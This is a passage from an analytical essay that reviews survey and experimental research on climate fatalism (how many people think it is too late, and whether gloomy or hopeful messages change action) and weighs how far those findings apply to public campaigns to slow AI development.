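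The researchers should survey everyone again after a month. If only about a quarter took part again, as in the study by Battiston and colleagues, each group would shrink to about 1,100, and the follow-up would probably miss a fall in support smaller than about five points. Paying people more to return would help raise the response rate.

Most people have already heard that AI is unstoppable, so the researchers could record at the start how often each participant had heard such claims, then send some participants a new message every week for two months. They would probably learn more from the ending that calls AI preventable than from the one that calls it inevitable, because fewer people are likely to have heard the first claim. If the preventable ending made people sign and donate more often without changing how much they wanted to slow AI, that would suggest that some of them had given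 up before the experiment began.

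## What research on climate fatalism shows

Researchers have measured fatalism about climate change for more than a decade, and several have run experiments that tried to make the problem look hopeless. Their results are the closest available evidence on how people behave when they think no one can control a danger.

### How many people think it is too late

The English Longitudinal Study of Ageing, which follows a representative sample of people aged 50 and over, first asked about attitudes to climate change in 2023 and 2024. Thirty percent agreed that "Climate Change is beyond control, it's too late to do anything about it", and 45% disagreed. In *Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people*, Di Gessa and Zaninotto (2026) used latent class analysis, the method Borwein and colleagues used for expectations about AI, to sort 6,572 respondents into five groups based on their answers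 to this and five other statements. They called one group, 11.1% of the sample, "risk-aware but fatalistic".

| Group | Share of sample | Agreed that it is too late | Would pay more for environmentally friendly products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged | 30% | 29% | 87% |
| Engaged | 31% | 21% | 60% |
| Risk-aware but fatalistic | 11% | 83% | 57% |
| Ambivalent or uncertain | 22% | 23% | 24% |
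| Dismissive | 6% | 20% | 29% |

Most people who said it was too late were not in the fatalistic group. About half were in the two engaged groups, based on multiplying each group's size by its rate of agreement. Some people's habit of agreeing with any survey statement cannot explain the highly engaged group's answers, since 88% of that group strongly disagreed that the environmental crisis had been exaggerated. Those in the group who said it was too late apparently thought climate change was serious and unstoppable, and most of the group would still pay to limit it.

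The fatalistic group was almost as willing as the engaged group to pay more for green products, and more than twice as willing as the ambivalent group. At least 39% of the fatalistic group must have thought it was too late and still been willing to pay more. People can easily say they would pay, but this was equally true of the ambivalent group, so indifference seems to discourage people more than pessimism does.

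The fatalistic label also covers people who may not be fatalists. More than 60% of the group agreed that the effects of climate change were too far in the future to worry them. An 85-year-old could reasonably agree with that without being a fatalist, and people aged 80 and over were ten percentage points more likely than people in their fifties to be in this group.

Di Gessa and Zaninotto found that voters were about five percentage points less likely than non-voters to be in the fatalistic group, after adjusting for age, education and other traits. Members of political parties, trade unions and environmental groups were about as likely to be in it as everyone else.

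People seldom say that it is too late to reduce global warming unless a pollster suggests it. In April 2013, US researchers asked people who accepted that global warming was happening an open-ended question about what, if anything, made them doubt that anyone could reduce it. Only 6% of those who answered said it was too late, and another 10% said that nature or God was in control. About 59% instead named an obstacle in human behaviour, such as lack of concern, greed, politics or countries' failure to cooperate.

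*Perspectives on climate action and the changing burden of infectious diseases* surveyed about 600 young Italian doctors and students. Nearly all of them called the climate crisis important and urgent, but 79, or about one in eight, thought nothing more could be done to limit its consequences.

### Whether fatalists do less

In *Unstoppable climate change?*, Mayer and Smith (2019) analysed two international surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. People who believed that climate change was unstoppable were less likely to have changed their behaviour and less willing to pay to address it. The belief also changed the link between seeing climate change as dangerous and acting on it. Mayer and Smith conclude that communicators should present climate change as a difficult but solvable problem, much as Harris does with AI.

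They write that the belief "reduces" people's response, but surveys taken at one time cannot show that the belief causes the change. Someone who does not want to pay higher prices has a motive to decide that paying would be pointless. People with little money may also be both more pessimistic and less able to pay. In England, people who were struggling financially or just getting by were about four points more likely to be in the fatalistic group than those who were managing very well.

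A US survey of 1,310 adults in December 2013 covered political action too. It left out people who were very sure that global warming was not happening. Respondents rated their agreement with reasons for hope and doubt, which the researchers combined into four scales:

- Constructive hope: people will act, for example because countries will cooperate.
- False hope: nature, a higher power or technology will solve the problem without us.
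- Constructive doubt: most people are unwilling to act or don't know what to do.
- Fatalistic doubt: nothing can be done, because it is too late or because humans can't fight Mother Nature.

The researchers also asked how likely people were to take 14 political actions, such as writing to officials or signing a petition, if someone they liked and respected asked them to. People who scored higher on fatalistic doubt were less willing. Among people with similar scores on the other three scales, those who scored one standard deviation higher on fatalistic doubt averaged 0.29 standard deviations lower in willingness to act and 0.25 standard deviations lower in support for climate policy.

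Constructive doubt, which is about whether people will act rather than whether they can, had the opposite association. People who thought that others were unwilling to act were slightly more willing to act themselves (by 0.09 standard deviations) and more supportive of climate policy (by 0.14). Willingness to act was strongest when people combined this doubt with hope that humanity could still succeed.

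However, the scale for fatalistic doubt does not isolate fatalism well. People who scored high on it also tended to score high on false hope, with a correlation of 0.64, although someone in despair should not also think that nature will take care of the problem. Many of these people may have thought that climate change was a natural cycle, which would explain both scores. They would then have had no reason to support a policy against it, even if they had not given up hope. The association between fatalism and inaction is probably smaller among people who think that humans are causing the warming.

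*Fear motivates and dread stalls* (2026) reports that people who felt more fearful when surveyed supported climate policy more, while those who felt more dread supported it less. Neither fear, dread nor helplessness predicted how much effort people put into a task that paid for trees.

### Experiments that make climate change look hopeless

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Individualist–Collectivist Differences in Climate Change Inaction*, tried to establish causation by changing what people believed. Some students at Nanjing University read a passage describing climate change as inherently intractable, while others read a neutral passage about global warming, acid rain and ozone depletion. All of them then picked the climate-friendly habits, such as eating less meat, from a list of ten and rated how likely they were to adopt the ones they picked.

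Students who read that the problem was intractable had an average willingness score of about 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with about 5.4 for the others. The difference of 0.73 standard deviations is large for a single short text.

There is reason to think the measured effect is too large. The researchers divided 198 students evenly between two groups, so each should have had 99, but only 83 completed the study in the group that read the neutral passage, compared with 98 in the other. If the least interested students left, those who remained would have been keener on average than the full group. Even if all 16 missing students had given the lowest possible score, their group would still have averaged about 4.7. Dropouts alone therefore cannot reverse the result, but they could have greatly exaggerated it.

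The paper also contains a statistical error. It measures how intractable people think climate change is on a scale from 4 to 16. A group that averages 14.5 on this scale cannot have a standard deviation above about 4, but the paper gives 5.6 for the students who read the discouraging passage. This makes it hard to tell how much the passage changed their beliefs.

Xiang and colleagues used "intractable" to mean that one person's actions cannot solve the problem, and this definition matters more for the comparison with AI. They measured it with statements such as "climate change couldn't be relieved by my day-to-day behavior". A student could agree with this and still think that a carbon tax would work. Reading the passage may even have persuaded some students that governments should act instead. Xiang and colleagues could not detect this because they asked only about daily habits.

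Muradova and Beauvais (2025), in *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, used a much longer and bleaker treatment in experiments with 1,738 people in the United Kingdom and 1,290 in the United States. Some participants played a 17- to 20-minute text game in which they lived through floods, fires, droughts, coastal erosion and food shortages about a hundred years from now. Every story ended badly whatever the player chose. Others played a fantasy game in which they defended a village from winged beasts.

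The climate game made people feel sadder, guiltier and more helpless. If helplessness makes people give up, the game should also have made them less willing to sign a petition demanding cuts in carbon emissions, but there was no clear drop. Among people who had played the fantasy game, 48% in the UK and 42% in the US were willing to sign. Among those who had played the climate game, the share was one point higher in the UK and two points higher in the US. These differences could be due to chance, but a fall of more than about four points is unlikely in either country. The game also made no reliable difference to support for fossil-fuel taxes, renewable-energy subsidies or a ban on inefficient appliances.

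Muradova and Beauvais nevertheless suggest that the disasters may have made people feel hopeless and so less willing to act, and that without empathy for future generations, such experiences may reduce support for climate policy. Their estimates don't support this. In the UK, the part of the game's effect that did not depend on empathy slightly raised policy support, and in the US it made no difference. They also estimated that people who felt more empathy because of the game were less willing to sign the petition. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned which game people played, but could not randomly assign how much empathy they felt.

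The game probably changed how people felt more than what they believed about politics. Players made choices about surviving a disaster in the 2120s, not about preventing one now. Someone could finish the game feeling helpless and still think that a government could cut emissions this year. Muradova and Beauvais did not ask players whether they thought so. Their results show that a bleak experience need not reduce support for action, but they don't show what happens when people come to believe that action is impossible.

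### Gloomy messages and effort

The largest experiment on climate messages found that gloomy messages increased some kinds of action and reduced others. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches that experts had proposed on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text.

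Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The gloomy messages raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who read them planted fewer trees than the comparison group. The messages did not reduce policy support on average, although they did reduce it among people who already had doubts about climate change.

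People who read about an overwhelming problem may have planted fewer trees because they thought a few trees would make no difference. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this possible, but they also found that the approaches that reduced tree planting were the ones that took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, and five approaches that had seemed useless or harmful appeared to increase tree planting. The gloomy messages were not among those five. The adjustment was exploratory, so it is still unclear how much of the fall in tree planting was due to despair.

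O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, tested a way to make people more resistant to messages of climate doom. Inoculation means warning people about a manipulative technique and showing them mild examples of it, so that they recognise it later. The researchers recruited 521 UK adults through Prolific and showed about half of them a short video about emotional manipulation in headlines, such as replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse". The others watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through a simulated social media feed containing four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four on other subjects.

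People who saw the video about manipulation rated the doom headlines 5.3 out of 7 for manipulativeness, compared with 4.4 in the other group. Both groups rated the ordinary climate headlines 3.3. The video improved people's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 0.68 standard deviations, without making them more suspicious of climate news in general. It worked about equally well for people on the political left and right.

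Its effects on behaviour were more modest. On average, people who had watched it disliked 1.08 of the four doom headlines and flagged 0.23, compared with 0.61 and 0.06 in the other group. They shared 0.18 headlines, compared with 0.32, though this difference only just reached significance. Intentions to reduce personal carbon emissions were almost identical in the two groups, at 3.32 and 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5.

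O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that doom messages may undermine climate action, because people who found the doom headlines more manipulative intended to do less. But those people may already have been less keen on climate action. Right-leaning participants, for example, rated both kinds of climate headline as more manipulative than left-leaning participants did. If finding headlines manipulative reduced people's intentions to act as much as the correlation implies, the video should have lowered those intentions by about 0.12 points. They did not fall, though the video may also have encouraged people in some other way that offset the effect. Since everyone saw doom headlines, the study cannot show what happens to people who see none.

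### How good news can reduce motivation

Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of progress motivates people to help reduce carbon emissions. Global emissions had stopped growing in 2014 for the first time in 40 years. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in reducing emissions. The optimistic message did not make people feel more able to help. Compared with people who read the pessimistic message, those who read the optimistic one saw climate change as less of a risk, felt less distressed and were less motivated to help reduce emissions.

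The comparison is with bad news, so it does not show that good news made people less motivated than reading nothing would have. Still, it shows a weakness in the advice to replace gloom with hope, because news that a problem is improving can reduce both despair and the sense that anyone needs to act.

One approach in the 63-country experiment aimed to convince people that collective action is effective, which is different from telling them that things are going well. It increased support for climate policy among people who had at least moderate belief in climate change, but it did not lead people to plant more trees. Even the most effective of the 11 approaches raised average policy support by only 2.6 points out of 100, so any average gain from this one was small. The most effective approach asked people to write a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they are doing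 about climate change now.

### Private behaviour and political action

Several of these studies measured what people do as consumers, which is a poor guide to whether they would take part in politics. The table shows what the experiments on discouraging or alarming messages measured.

| Experiment | What people read, played or watched | Private behaviour | Policy support or political action |
|---|---|---|---|
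| Xiang and colleagues | Text saying climate change is intractable | Less willing to adopt low-carbon habits | Not measured |
| Muradova and Beauvais | Game with only bad endings | Not measured | No reliable change in policy support or willingness to sign a petition |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Gloomy messages | Fewer trees planted | No fall in policy support on average, but a fall among doubters |
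| O'Boyle and colleagues | Video warning about doom messages | No change in intentions to cut own emissions | Not measured |

In the experiments, only private action fell. In the two that measured policy support, discouraging people barely changed it, except among those who already doubted climate change. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which fatalists supported climate policy less and were less willing to act politically. The surveys may have counted sceptics as fatalists, or a game and a few bleak paragraphs may be too brief to create a settled belief that nothing can be done, which some people take years to reach.

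People who lose faith in politics may also do more in private. *Distrust and reflexive impotence in the net zero transition* (Ainscough, Lewis and Farrow, 2024) studied 41 people in the UK who met online four times between September 2021 and January 2022 to hear from experts and discuss how the country could reach net zero emissions. By the end, 16 felt more pessimistic about reaching the target and nine felt more optimistic. The group was too small for a statistical test, and many had chosen to buy an electric car or make similar changes before they joined.

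Most participants came to see the government as having the greatest power and duty to act. Yet many thought it would not, because voters would punish it for demanding sacrifices and business had too much influence over it. Many also doubted that voting, lobbying or protest would make it act. They turned instead to household changes and community projects, even though they had agreed that household changes would not be enough.

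These participants had low external efficacy but were not fatalists, since they thought the government could solve the problem if it chose to. Measuring only their recycling and home insulation would not have shown how far they had withdrawn from politics.

Few studies have tried to re-engage people in climate action. Castiglione, Brick and colleagues (2026), in *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators*, ran a six-week course of lessons and activities for 31 university students in the Netherlands and compared them with 27 others. They report increases in climate advocacy, activism and civic participation. They recorded behaviour over two-week periods before the course, after it and three months later, which is better than asking once about intentions. But with so few students, the result needs repeating. A larger US comparison of messages, *Behavioral interventions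 motivate action to address climate change* (2025), measured only intentions, and the researchers note that effort, cost or forgetting may stop people from carrying them out.

### How far AI resembles climate change

Someone who says it is too late to prevent climate change is partly right about the physics, because the carbon dioxide that people have already emitted will keep affecting the climate whatever governments decide now. Expert-level AI, by contrast, would exist only if a few companies chose to build it, and no physical process would continue the work if they all stopped training larger models. Someone who thinks AI is unstoppable is therefore making a claim about what companies and governments will do.

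The climate surveys carry over imperfectly to AI because some of the Americans who scored high on fatalistic doubt thought that humans can't fight Mother Nature, a belief with no close equivalent in AI. The nearest is technological determinism, but a law that works could disprove that, while it couldn't disprove the belief that warming is a natural cycle.

Climate change and advanced AI differ less in who causes them than it may seem. The British Psychological Society cites a Guardian investigation that linked twenty fossil fuel companies to a third of all greenhouse gas emissions. But cutting those emissions would require billions of the companies' customers to heat their homes and travel in other ways. A government could limit the training of the most powerful AI models without asking most households to change anything, at least until people had come to rely on such models.

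Xiang and colleagues cite an estimate that a plant-based diet saves 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year per person, which is tiny but real. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much one person slows AI by refusing to use a chatbot, and the effect is probably close to zero. Findings about low-carbon habits and tree planting are therefore the least applicable to AI. People who despair of climate politics can still insulate their homes, but those who despair of AI politics have no such substitute, so they may do nothing or campaign against a local data centre instead.

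Climate harm also mostly increases gradually with warming. Warming of 2.4°C does less harm than 2.7°C, so a person who has given up on the best outcome still has a reason to prevent the worst. By contrast, people often describe the gravest AI risks as thresholds, such as a system escaping human control. Suppose a campaign achieves a tenth of what the voter with $2,000 at stake wanted. If every bit of delay makes her safer, that partial success is worth about $200 to her. If only preventing the system altogether would help, the partial success is worth nothing, and she has much less reason to join a campaign that she expects to fall short.

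By this reasoning, fatalism could discourage people more over AI than over climate change. But the contrast is only partial, because parts of the climate have tipping points and AI's effects on jobs, privacy and schools come gradually. Delaying a threshold can also help if researchers use the time to make the technology safer, which is the argument for pacing. If campaigners explain what an extra year would make possible, they would give pessimists a reason to act that the warning alone does not.

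In the World Poll, an international survey, 74% of Americans wanted their government to do more to fight global warming, which is close to the shares who want AI regulated more and developed more slowly. The climate case therefore gives some idea of what a majority of this size achieves by itself.

Concern about climate change has not produced many activists in Britain. Ainscough and colleagues cite figures showing that 82% of UK adults were fairly or very concerned in spring 2023, while about 13% were politically active in support of cutting emissions. At least 69% were therefore concerned but inactive. If the 30% of older people in England who thought it was too late are typical of all adults, and every one of them was concerned and inactive, they would still make up less than half of that 69%, so most concerned but inactive people would have another reason. This fits the evidence on AI,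 where most people seem to give other issues priority and despair may explain the inaction of a minority.

In a 2013 survey, people who doubted that others would act on climate change were more engaged with the issue, while people who thought nobody could act were less engaged. This is the most useful climate finding for AI, though it is a correlation from a single survey. If the pattern holds for AI, people who expect companies to race ahead and governments to let them could be among the most willing to campaign, and only those who think no government could intervene would stay away. The distinction should carry over better than most climate findings because it concerns how people judge other people, which is the main uncertainty with AI.

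The finding about gloomy messages probably applies to AI too. Sharing a frightening video about superhuman AI is as easy as sharing one about the climate, so a warning that spreads widely may still bring few people to a meeting. The 12% rise in sharing is no reason to expect a similar rise in costly action. But the fall in tree planting may have been due to tiredness, so it is weak evidence that frightening people about AI would discourage them from acting.

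News of progress could affect AI campaigns in the way Hornsey and Fielding found. When Anthropic delayed a training run, people who wanted AI slowed could have taken it as a sign that the companies were dealing with the danger, although the delay probably gained only a few days. A headline about it might have made some readers both less fatalistic and less worried.
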